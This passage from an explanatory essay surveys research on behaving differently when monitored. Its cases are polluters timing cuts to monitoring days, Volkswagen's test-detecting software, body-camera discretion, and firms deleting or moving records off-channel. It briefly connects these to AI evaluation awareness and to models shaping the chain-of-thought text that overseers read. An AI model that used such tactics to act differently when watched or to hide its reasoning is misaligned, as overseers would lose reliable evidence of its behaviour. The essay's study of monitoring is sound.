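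After these closures, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others, compared with similar sites in the same state. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without polluting more on other days to compensate, so the displacement share is close to 0. The schedule made one day in six slightly cleaner and, as far as Zou could tell, no day dirtier. The harm is that the record understates pollution, because the EPA treats the monitored days as representative of all days.

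A gap of 1.6% would rarely change a county's legal status, but it is an average over long periods with little risk of exceeding the limit and a few with high risk. The gap was more than 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean.

Factories do not usually see last month's readings and would struggle to coordinate with one another, so Zou looked at local governments. Many of them issue advisories when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. The 6,232 advisories in the records were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The schedule therefore influenced the timing of only about 100 advisories, too few to explain the whole gap.

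Industry probably contributed the rest. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can postpone work for a day. Coal power plants, which often run around the clock, cannot easily do so. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the counties differ in many ways and the satellite reading for a square can't be traced to a particular plant.

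At sites sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. A random schedule might be a cheaper remedy, but it couldn't be kept secret from the local agencies, which run the monitors and would have to know when to send their staff.

### Monitors that go offline

An authority that expects bad air can also stop measuring it. In September 2013, New Jersey officials caused five days of traffic jams by closing two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution. A state air monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap since it was installed, which the EPA attributed to faulty equipment.

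Because a single case could be a coincidence, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined the monitor's readings around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. Local agencies issue these alerts from their own forecasts, so the alerts show when the agencies expected bad air. The monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of scheduled days. That rate was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert, and more than 28 points lower around the alert day itself. To test whether chance could explain the drop, the researchers replaced the alerts with 21 random dates and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the draws gave a change as large as the real one.

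The rules typically allow a monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of its averages. An agency can therefore lower its average by missing readings on the most polluted days, although readings missed at random would not bias it.

Mu and colleagues ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to operate every day. At the usual 5% threshold, the test would flag about 68 of them as suspicious by chance, but it flagged about 159. The excess came from monitors that lost readings around alerts, not those that gained them. The typical monitor showed no change. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, where the test flagged 23 of 86.

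EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance so that they are ready for a coming episode. Motives can't be determined from the data, and some shutdowns probably did happen for this reason. But maintenance does not readily explain why monitors in counties that violated the air standards were 56% more likely to look suspicious, or why suspicious monitors also missed more readings in dirtier years generally. Bad weather does not seem to have disabled the equipment either, since statistical models that used weather data could not predict the missing days. Agencies often switch off carbon monoxide monitors for part of the year, and the simplest version of the test wrongly classified some of these seasonal shutdowns as strategic.

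The record understates pollution, whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing fine-particle readings from nearby monitors and from models that use satellite data. At the suspicious monitors, estimated pollution was above the level of the annual standard on 23% of the days with missing readings. At the other monitors, pollution on those days was similar to pollution on other days.

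### Upstream and downstream of a water station

China's government set up a network of river monitoring stations in the 1990s, largely for scientific purposes, and chose the sites based on features such as the water's depth and speed. In 2003 it set a water quality target for each station, and the readings began to affect the promotion of local officials. Stations detect only pollution that flows down to them, so a plant just downstream of a station doesn't affect the official's reading, even if it pollutes as much as a plant just upstream.

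He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared plants on the two sides of 161 stations. They used a regression discontinuity, as in the study of Chilean audits, but with distance from the station in place of an importance score. Plants immediately upstream emitted 52% to 57% less organic pollution than plants immediately downstream. The upstream plants also ran for about 200 fewer hours a year and had, on average, one more wastewater treatment system. Productivity among polluting firms was at least 24% lower on the upstream side.

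The productivity gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and opened in 2003, when the readings started to matter for careers, so the location of the stations does not explain it. The gap appeared only in polluting industries, only within about five kilometres of a station, and mainly in cities whose leaders could still be promoted.

Misreporting is harder to rule out, because the plants supplied their own emissions figures and auditors checked only a random selection. He and colleagues point out that Chinese law bars officials from using these figures to punish a plant, so the plants had little to gain by lying. The productivity data come from a separate survey. In that survey, upstream firms owned more capital but did not produce more, as expected if they had bought treatment equipment. The gap was also larger at automated stations. He and colleagues infer that officials with manually operated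 stations had sometimes altered the readings instead of cleaning up the plants.

A difference between the two sides could mean that upstream plants had become cleaner or that downstream plants had become dirtier. To find out which, the researchers replaced the downstream plants with similar ones that were not near any station. They found no significant spillover, so downstream plants seem to have carried on much as they would have without a station nearby. As in the American air study, the displacement share was apparently close to 0 and the readings gave too favourable a picture. That share may have risen later. Firms did not avoid the upstream side during the study period, which ended in 2007, but later data show them beginning to do so, and plants that move downstream shift their pollution there.

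Officials can limit enforcement by both place and time. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018), an earlier presentation of the research, describes an internal order from December 2017 in which a Chinese city closed a list of polluting firms until the readings at its three stations met the national standard. Even constant monitoring may leave gaps. VoxChina's *Pollution in the Rain* mentions anecdotal reports of plants that release wastewater during rain.

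### A car that recognised its test

Polluters near an air monitor needed a calendar. Volkswagen's diesel cars worked out for themselves when a test was under way.

Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers. The fixed pattern makes results comparable across models, but carmakers know it in advance and few real journeys resemble it. In September 2015 the EPA sent Volkswagen a notice of violation that described how the company had exploited this. The engine software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, for example, the car runs for many minutes without anyone turning the steering wheel. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. Otherwise it weakened them, and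 emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary routes. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it by factors of roughly 5 to 35 on the road. The third car mostly stayed within the limit on the same kinds of route, so difficult driving conditions are unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

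The road tests established a gap between road and laboratory emissions, but not that anyone had intended it. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that reduced emissions only slightly. It admitted to the test-detecting software after regulators refused to approve the next year's models without an adequate explanation. An independent check can expose a difference between tested and untested behaviour, but proving the cause usually requires access to the mechanism, in this case the code. Researchers face a similar problem with evaluation awareness in AI models.

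### Hospitals during survey weeks

People who behave better only when observed are not always trying to deceive. Most American hospitals depend on accreditation by bodies such as The Joint Commission, whose surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and spend about a week watching how staff work. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths among patients admitted in those weeks.

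"Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals" used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. It compared about 245,000 admissions during survey weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during a survey, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during surveys (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the surveys caused this difference, about 290 fewer patients died, though the interval allows for anything from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was larger, 0.38 points.

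The surveys are unannounced, so a hospital could not have arranged to admit healthier patients that week, and the number and characteristics of patients were similar to those in the surrounding weeks. Comparing each survey week with the weeks on either side also removes most seasonal patterns. The researchers assigned random survey dates 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the results. Death is a definite outcome, so measurement error is a minor concern.

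The measure also makes deception an unlikely explanation. Staff might pretend to follow procedures while surveyors watch, but pretending would not keep patients alive for the next 30 days. Volkswagen's cars did emit less in laboratory tests, but their emissions on the road, where people breathe the air, stayed high. The hospitals' improvement, by contrast, reached the people accreditation exists to protect, because fewer of the patients treated during inspections died.

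However, Barnett and colleagues found that mortality returned to its earlier level after the surveyors left. It did not rise above that level, so hospitals do not seem to have merely postponed deaths or followed better care during the survey with worse care afterwards. But a survey report still describes a hospital at its most careful, and a patient who relies on it will expect slightly better care than the hospital usually provides.

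The study cannot show what staff did differently. Rates of a common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest in hospital and several other safety problems did not change significantly. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, a news article about the study, Jena suggested that staff concentrate harder when observed and that fewer distractions might help patients at other times. If he is right, hospitals might be able to keep some of the effect without surveyors. If the effect depends on effort that staff can sustain for only a week, more frequent surveys might achieve less each time.

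### After an audit

Hospitals relaxed after the surveyors left, and they could reasonably expect no return visit for many months. Taxpayers may also relax after an audit, even when the risk of another has not changed.

In a typical laboratory experiment on taxes, participants earn money over many rounds and decide each time how much to declare. A computer audits them with the same probability in every round, whether or not it audited them in the last one. Participants nevertheless tend to declare less immediately after an audit. Mittone (2006), in *Dynamic Behaviour in Tax Evasion*, called this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who hid in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place. *Misperception of Chance and Loss Repair*, by Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), takes its title from the two main explanations. People may wrongly believe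 that another audit has become unlikely, or they may want to win back what they paid in fines.

Experimenters control the audit risk in a laboratory, so they can separate these motives from a real change in that risk. Their results do not show whether people behave the same way with their own tax returns and much larger sums.

DeBacker, Heim, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit by the US Internal Revenue Service and then pulled back sharply. The researchers consider this consistent with a strategic response, in which a firm treats the period after an audit as relatively safe and becomes more cautious as the next one approaches. Such a firm need not be making the laboratory participants' mistake, because if auditors rarely return within three years, it can roughly predict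 when the next audit will come.

The same researchers found a different pattern among individuals in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2018). People chosen at random for a tax audit reported more income in the following years. Random selection matters because authorities usually audit returns that look unusual, and an unusual year tends to be followed by a more normal one even without an audit. The firms in the corporate study were not chosen at random, so whatever drew the auditors to a firm may also have affected its later tax position.

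The two groups may also have learned different things from being audited. A large corporation employs tax specialists and expects repeated audits, so it mainly learns from one more audit when the next is likely. Many individuals have never been audited, and their first audit may convince them that the authority is watching more closely than they had thought. This explanation would fit both results, but neither study tested it directly, and some of the contrast could be due to the difference in how the authority chose whom to audit.

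## Body cameras and control over the recording

Police officers can often switch off their body cameras, whereas a firm that expects an audit can plan around it but can't stop it. In most departments, officers start the recording by pressing a button, so they help decide what the people monitoring them will be able to see.

### From the button to the reviewer

Footage exposes misconduct only if the officer records the encounter, somebody watches the recording, and that person recognises the misconduct. The probability in the deterrence condition is therefore a product:

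P(detection) = P(recorded) × P(watched) × P(recognised).

Suppose an officer records 90% of encounters, supervisors watch a random 1% of recordings, and they recognise misconduct four times out of five. The chance of detection is 0.72%, so the penalty would have to be about 139 times the gain to deter a calculating officer. If the other person in the encounter complains, an investigator will look for that recording, and the chance rises to 72%. An officer who leaves the camera off before misbehaving reduces the chance of detection to zero in both cases.

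Departments restrict this choice with rules about when to record. Officers in Washington, DC, must start recording as soon as they receive a call or begin any police action on their own initiative. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) describes a stricter rule for a set of trials in several cities. Officers had to switch the camera on as they left the car for any interaction with the public and tell people they were being recorded. Even this rule had exceptions, such as serious sexual offences and conversations with informants, and officers had to judge when one applied.

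Many cameras also have a buffer. On standby, the camera films continuously, usually without sound, and keeps only the last 30 seconds or so. Departments can set the length of the buffer. When the officer presses the record button, the camera saves those seconds at the start of the recording. In January 2017 a Baltimore officer put a bag of drugs in an alley, walked out to the street, pressed the button and went back to find the bag. The buffer had captured him placing it there. He said he was re-enacting a genuine discovery, but a judge convicted him of fabricating evidence. An officer can defeat the buffer by waiting until the camera has overwritten the relevant seconds, or by turning the power off.

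Once the footage is uploaded to a server, the department takes over most of the decisions about it, including how long to keep it and, within the limits set by law and the courts, whether to release it. Chicago withheld its video of an officer shooting 17-year-old Laquan McDonald for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release in November 2015. Officers had reported that McDonald was advancing on them with a knife, but the video showed him veering away. That recording came from a dashboard camera, but a department can withhold body-camera footage in the same way. Because the department may already know what the footage contains, withholding it mainly makes it harder for outsiders to demand a penalty.

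Officers produce far more footage than supervisors can watch. In the Washington trial described below, officers assigned cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging just over 11 minutes. The 1,189 officers in that group therefore uploaded roughly 145,000 hours a year, enough to occupy 80 full-time viewers. Truleo, a company that sells review software, says in a press release that most American departments review less than 1% of their footage (*Paterson Police Department reports a 50% increase in camera activations*, 2024). Truleo has an interest in a low figure, but academic researchers also describe the reviewed share as a small fraction.

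### Trials in Rialto and Washington

The first randomised trial of body cameras ran for 12 months from February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. All 54 frontline officers took part. The researchers randomly assigned shifts instead of officers, so the same people wore cameras on 489 shifts and went without them on 499.

Officers reported 8 uses of force on camera shifts and 17 on the others. The rate without cameras was about twice as high, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few incidents. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.91 to 4.78 times the rate with cameras, a range that includes equal rates. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted incidents per contact with the public instead of per shift.

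The trial became better known for a year-on-year fall of about 90% in complaints, from 24 in the year before to 3 during it. Two of the three complaints came from camera shifts and one from a shift without cameras, so the randomised comparison provides no evidence that cameras reduced complaints. Force also fell over time, even on shifts without cameras. There were 17 incidents on those shifts, compared with about 34 for half of all shifts the year before, when the department recorded 67 in total.

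The Rialto researchers suggest that officers learned restraint on camera shifts and carried it over to shifts without cameras. If so, the displacement share is negative, and the comparison between shifts understates the cameras' effect. But a before-and-after comparison in one department can't rule out other causes, such as a change in what officers reported as force.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock avoided some of these problems with a much larger trial in Washington, DC, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019). They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. Some officers never used their cameras and some in the control group obtained one, but the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned. This kept the comparison fair, since officers who don't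 use their cameras may differ from those who do.

In the seven police districts, officers assigned cameras reported an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, which gives a 95% interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The estimate for complaints was 57 more, with an interval from about 23 fewer to 137 more. Yokum and colleagues also found no statistically significant effect on arrests, other police activity or court outcomes.

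These intervals are consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a fall in complaints as large as Rialto's. A 90% fall would be consistent with them only if Washington's officers had previously drawn fewer than about 26 complaints per 1,000 officers a year. Rialto's 54 frontline officers had drawn 24, or about 440 per 1,000.

### Recording at the officer's discretion

Ariel and colleagues thought officers' control over when to record might explain why results varied so much. They analysed ten trials that, like Rialto's, randomly assigned shifts. On average, cameras made no difference to the use of force, but results differed between sites by more than chance would readily explain. They therefore grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the recording rules. They counted a site as non-compliant if its police force openly gave officers discretion. They also checked the camera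 data for recordings made on control shifts and for camera shifts with no recordings.

| How officers used the cameras | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, relative to control shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on all shifts | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Used discretion on camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Used discretion on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

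The last group accounts for more than three-quarters of the officers but reveals little, because officers there could record on either kind of shift.

Ariel and colleagues concluded that cameras can reduce force when officers have little discretion over them. This may be right, but the design cannot establish it. Shifts were randomly assigned to have cameras, so the comparison within each site is sound, but sites were not randomly assigned to strict or loose recording. A police force that can get its officers to record every encounter may also have supervisors who act on what they see, and cameras might have reduced force there under a looser rule too. The strict group was also small, with three sites, two of which had only 22 and 23 officers and 134 shifts each.

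The 71% increase is puzzling. Officers may have turned their cameras on when an encounter was already becoming violent. That would make recorded encounters look more violent than unrecorded ones, but it would not by itself increase the total force used on camera shifts. Ariel and colleagues suggest that turning on a camera during a confrontation may provoke the suspect.

The increase could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Officers report their own use of force, and they have more reason to report it when they know a recording exists. The researchers also measured force per arrest. If officers use force 20 times in 200 arrests, the rate is 10%. If cameras make them more cautious and they make only 150 arrests, the same 20 uses of force give a rate of about 13%. A fall in arrests is plausible, since Ariel and colleagues cite a trial in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers with cameras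 were less likely to make arrests.

A trial with 436 officers in Phoenix looked at individual incidents. Assigning an officer a camera made no difference by itself to arrests or complaints. When officers switched their cameras on, the incident was more likely to involve an arrest or force and less likely to lead to a complaint. The researchers used a statistical method intended to separate the effect of recording from the officer's reasons for recording. If the method did not fully succeed, some of the pattern may reflect officers switching their cameras on when they expected trouble.

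A trial could determine the effect of discretion by randomly assigning officers to strict or loose recording rules. Yokum and colleagues leave this question to further experiments of this kind, as does the criminologist Cynthia Lum in *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020), a news release about a review she led.

### Why cameras often had no measurable effect

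Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies in *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* and found no clear or consistent effect on most of what officers and citizens do, including arrests and assaults on police. They remained substantially uncertain whether cameras affected officers' use of force. Cameras did reduce complaints, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers had treated people better or people had become less willing to complain. Someone with a weak grievance might drop it on learning that a recording exists.

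The reviewers had several possible explanations for the differences between studies. *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on Officer and Citizen Behaviors*, Lum's presentation of the review, lists officers' discretion, compliance with the study and contamination of control groups among the features they examined. The Washington trial is the best place to test such explanations because it was large and Yokum and colleagues looked into several of them.

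Yokum and colleagues found small and statistically insignificant effects in all seven of Washington's police districts, although the districts started with considerably different levels of force and complaints. That counts against the idea that cameras help wherever the starting level is high. But all seven districts belong to one department, so the result can't show what cameras would do in a much worse one. Washington's officers may already have behaved well, leaving the cameras little to improve.

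Officers may also have been used to being filmed, since residents often record the police on their phones and the city has many fixed cameras. Yokum and colleagues therefore looked separately at force used at night, when other cameras are less likely to capture it, and again found no effect. They had not planned this test in advance.

Cameras could also have changed the behaviour of officers who did not wear them. About a third of calls in Washington involved officers from both groups, which put many control officers within view of a colleague's camera. If both groups had improved equally, comparing them would show no effect. But use of force and complaints should then have fallen in both groups after the cameras were introduced, and Yokum and colleagues found no such change.

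This kind of spillover does seem to occur elsewhere. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide to programme evaluations, describes a trial that also included districts with no cameras. Officers who wore cameras drew fewer complaints than colleagues in the same districts who did not, and those colleagues drew fewer than officers in the districts with no cameras. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) named this effect in *Contagious Accountability*.

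Yokum and colleagues saw no sign that officers had widely adapted to the cameras by not recording. On 98% of days in 2016, the department averaged at least one video for each call that an officer with a camera attended. On the remaining days, it still had 96% of the expected number of videos.

These figures rule out a general refusal to record, but they can't rule out a selective one. A daily average can hide an unrecorded call if another call produced two videos, and the calls don't include stops that officers start themselves. The number of videos also doesn't show whether a recording began before or after the important moment. Misconduct may also be rare enough for a high recording rate to miss all of it. An officer who behaves badly in one encounter in a hundred, and leaves the camera off only for that one, still records 99% of encounters.

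The remaining explanation is that officers recorded their encounters but did not expect anyone to watch the footage. Unwatched footage does little to raise the chance of being caught. This would also explain why complaints respond more consistently than other outcomes, since investigators are most likely to check footage after a complaint. The Washington trial did not vary the chance of review, so it cannot test this explanation. More recent trials come closer, because they introduced automatic review for some officers and kept the usual arrangements for others.

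### Software that reviews every recording

Truleo's software transcribes the audio from body cameras and searches the text for professional and unprofessional language and for events such as frisks, pursuits and uses of force. Supervisors receive alerts and ratings. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes a case in Alameda, California, where the software rated an officer as highly professional, partly for quickly explaining the reason for a traffic stop. The police in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to use the software to review all their footage, and the company counted about 30 departments as customers when ProPublica reported on it.

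Officers' unions have resisted AI analysis of body camera footage. Seattle's police department tried the software and dropped it in early 2023, shortly before the union publicly accused the department of spying on officers. Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023) reported the department's explanation that it had ended the trial because of reactions to news coverage. Civil liberties groups had also objected on behalf of the public. Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) later suggested that the union's opposition may have mattered more. In 2024 the union still wanted to negotiate over any such system, according to NHPR.

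Such negotiations can determine how much automatic review changes the penalty an officer faces. A department that agrees to use ratings only for coaching may detect more misconduct without punishing more of it. National rules do not settle the question either, since the United States had no consistent framework for police use of AI as of July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

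#### What changed under automatic review

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) describes two randomised trials in large American police agencies, with analyses registered in advance. In a department under a consent decree (a court-enforced agreement to reform), automatic review significantly reduced substandard professionalism. In an agency without outside oversight, it instead increased the number of highly professional interactions. The paper calls the findings "mixed but positive" and attributes the difference to the agencies' circumstances. This explanation is plausible, but two agencies are too few to test it.

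Stirm Group's press release, *Study*, describes what appear to be the same trials, with 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado, and 180 deputies in Richland County, South Carolina. It says the software "drastically reduces" unprofessional behaviour, a stronger claim than any in the paper's summary.

A trial in two smaller Arizona departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, also measured use of force and complaints. Just under 100 officers took part, according to Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, an interview with one of the researchers. For six months the software reviewed the footage of a randomly chosen group. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that these officers received more ratings of high professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction.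 It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results weakened once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

If cameras had fallen short of expectations mainly because too little footage was reviewed, near-certain review should have produced large and consistent improvements. The Arizona results do not show that, although a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. The software also works from a transcript, so it is better suited to catching an insult than an unnecessary shove.

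In Arizona, and apparently in the other two trials, the software that monitored the officers also produced the professionalism ratings. Officers who learn which phrases score well can raise their ratings without treating people any better, and NHPR raises the question of whether officers will cater to the software. *Artificial intelligence in police research* offers some reassurance, reporting that an AI program's ratings of footage correlated with earlier coding by trained observers. However, the officers in that footage had not been working under the program, and the correlation could weaken among officers who know how it will score them.

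An independent check would use human observers who do not see the software's ratings, or interviews with the people officers stopped. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, also recommends independent testing of the claimed benefits.

Changes that officers make only to satisfy the software can still help the people they stop. In *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) analysed how New York officers ask for permission to search people. The word "search" came up in about 46% of these encounters and "consent" in about 13%. Only 3.2% contained both words and a question confirming that the person agreed, as the department's guide recommends. If officers began to use the full wording only to satisfy a program, more people would still hear a clear request that they could refuse.

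#### The recordings that do not exist

Automatic review can bring P(watched) close to 1, but it can't examine an encounter that the officer did not record. It may also give officers more reason to switch the camera off, because an officer who once faced a 1% chance of review now faces near certainty. If P(recognised) is 80%, switching the camera off during an act of misconduct used to reduce the officer's risk of detection by 0.8 percentage points, but under automatic review it reduces that risk by about 80 percentage points.

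Truleo claims the opposite for Paterson, reporting in a press release that camera activations rose by 50% after the department adopted its software. Supervisors who receive regular reports on footage may notice more quickly when an officer has none. But the figure comes from the vendor, and a before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the increase the software caused. More recording would also make it harder to interpret Truleo's claim that officers' highly professional language tripled. If officers had started to record more routine, friendly encounters, the amount of polite language on file would have grown even if nobody had become more polite.

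A department can find missing recordings more easily by comparing footage with records the officer does not control, such as the dispatcher's call log. Some cameras start automatically when an officer draws a weapon or turns on the car's emergency lights. Neither method reliably covers a stop an officer makes on foot and never reports.

Footage can expose some of those stops. New York officers need reasonable suspicion to detain someone and must document the stop, so an officer can avoid scrutiny by filing no report. Voigt and colleagues trained models to recognise from an officer's language when an encounter amounted to a detention. They found that the models could pick out likely undocumented stops for human reviewers, and they expect that running the models on more of the department's footage would uncover large numbers of them. To hide a stop from this check, an officer would have to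 avoid recording it as well as reporting it.

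## Document review and changes in what gets written down

In document review, courts, regulators, journalists or software read an organisation's records to find out what people there did and why. Those people produced the evidence themselves, often with time to think about who might read it. An email contains only what its author chose to write, whereas police footage shows whatever happened in front of the camera.

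Software can search millions of emails for a name or a phrase, so a shortage of reviewers matters less for text than for video. Document review depends more on whether revealing sentences exist where reviewers can reach them. A monitored agent can write less, write elsewhere, or word things differently. AI developers who read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before it answers, also rely on evidence that the monitored system produces.

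Document review has some deterrent effect even on agents who evade it, because working without records is harder. A dispatcher who is afraid to text 20 drivers to use the ditch has to phone each of them, and has no record of the instruction if a driver later denies receiving it.

### Bankers' messages on personal phones

US rules require brokers and investment advisers to keep their business communications so that regulators can inspect them. An employee who messages a client on WhatsApp from a personal phone usually leaves no record in the firm's archive. Regulators call such messages off-channel communications.

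JPMorgan paid $200 million in December 2021 for failing to monitor its employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage. According to Finance Magnates, a trade publication, 16 firms paid another $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ran the campaign and together imposed nearly $3.6 billion in penalties, by Compliance Week's count. The SEC's share was $2.3 billion from 95 actions, according to its April 2026 results as cited in iPlum's *After $2.3 Billion in Off-Channel Penalties, Has SEC Enforcement Changed Direction?* iPlum sells message archiving to financial firms.

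The SEC found "pervasive and longstanding" violations in one group of 16 firms, which paid $81 million. Dodd Frank Update reports that some senior leaders had used unapproved channels too. Firms also had to admit the facts, which SEC settlements often do not require.

The SEC penalised the firms for the missing records, whatever the messages had said. If it had punished only harmful messages, staff would have had a reason to send those messages off-channel. The SEC still had to find out that records were missing, so it offered lower penalties to firms that reported themselves. An SEC enforcement official listed six factors that affected the size of a penalty, and Carlton Fields' *SEC Penalties for Off-Channel Communications* reports that self-reporting mattered most. In August 2024, 26 firms agreed to pay $392.75 million. The three that had reported themselves paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million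 and $1.6 million, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million, although the SEC also took each firm's size into account.

The campaign has since wound down. In January 2025, shortly before the US administration changed, the SEC announced settlements with 12 more firms. The law firm White & Case correctly suspected that this might be the last large group (*SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*, 2025). In April 2026, the SEC's new leadership criticised the campaign, saying that the cases identified no direct harm to investors and did little to protect them, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

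That criticism is partly fair, because a firm can be fined equally for missing records whether its staff were arranging lunch or hiding a fraud. But regulators can't easily find harm in messages that a firm failed to keep, so the lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none. Firms must still keep records, but the chance of a penalty for failing to do so has probably fallen. Inspectors are also free to relax in Tsebelis's inspection game, although here a change of government seems to have mattered more than a fall in violations.

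Nobody has published a good estimate of how many business messages moved to personal phones, or how many moved back after the fines. The total fines measure enforcement, and would be much the same if staff had switched to an app that investigators have not yet asked about.

### Google's chats and its advice to staff

Google's employees could avoid leaving records while using the company's own systems. From 2008, Google routinely deleted chat messages between employees, typically after 24 hours, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. American companies may generally delete such messages until they expect a lawsuit, when they must preserve anything that may be relevant to it.

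Three federal judges criticised how Google handled this duty, each in a different antitrust case. In the first, over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that the company had left automatic deletion on after the litigation began and let employees decide which chats to keep. Courthouse News reports that he had ordered Google to hand over about 52,000 additional chats that February. That figure covers only chats that survived, so it doesn't show how many were deleted.

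Google also trained employees in what to write, in training called "Communicate with Care". The law firm Sidley's summary of Donato's ruling quotes a rule against communicating when angry or tired, which many employers might give. Google also warned employees in this training that somebody could copy an "off the record" chat into an email or document, where it might last much longer. Edelman, a critic of the company, writes in the blog post *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* that other training material recommended chat as "better than email" because Google did not retain it in the same way.

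Employees also learned how to keep emails out of court. In the US, attorney-client privilege lets people withhold confidential exchanges with a lawyer if their purpose is to obtain legal advice. Google told employees to address the email to a lawyer, mark it as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. The Justice Department (2022) alleged in a court motion that employees had used this method for almost a decade to hide ordinary business discussions. It asked the court to order the release of emails between non-lawyers that included a lawyer who never replied. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, acknowledged marking emails as privileged merely to show that they were confidential, according to one of the rulings, cited in Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.

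Google replied that it keeps only useful data and that a short-lived chat is like a phone call or a conversation in person, according to 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence*. The comparison is reasonable for everyday chats, since no court expects a company to record conversations in its corridors. In the case about its search engine, Google also pointed to memos it had sent to employees whose records were relevant. Sidley reports that these memos told employees not to discuss the subjects of the lawsuit in chat, and to preserve the messages if they did. This defence is weaker because the memos let the employees whose words might cause trouble decide whether to preserve them. Police officers have the same discretion over when to start a body camera.

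The consequences for Google varied. Donato decided to tell the jury in the app-store case that it could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google. Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the search case without a jury in August 2024, wrote that he was "taken aback" by the company's efforts to avoid a paper trail. He imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without assuming anything about the deleted chats. Judge Leonie Brinkema, in the online advertising case, wrote that the company's conduct "may well be sanctionable".

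An instruction like Donato's reduces the gain from deletion. If a jury assumes that a missing message was as damaging as the other side claims, the company might as well have kept it. But the instruction also hurts a company with harmless chats and a careless deletion policy. Mehta's approach avoids this injustice but leaves companies an incentive to delete evidence, because they face a sanction only if the remaining evidence fails to settle the case.

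The rulings establish what Google told its employees and which records it failed to keep, but they can't show whether the deleted chats contained anything incriminating or how many conversations moved from email to chat because of the training.

### Officials and freedom-of-information laws

Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request government records. An official who fears such a request can phone a colleague instead of emailing, use a private account or delete emails. Individual cases are well documented. In 2015, for example, the information commissioner of British Columbia found that government staff had "triple deleted" emails, removing them from their inboxes, deleted-items folders and backup folders.

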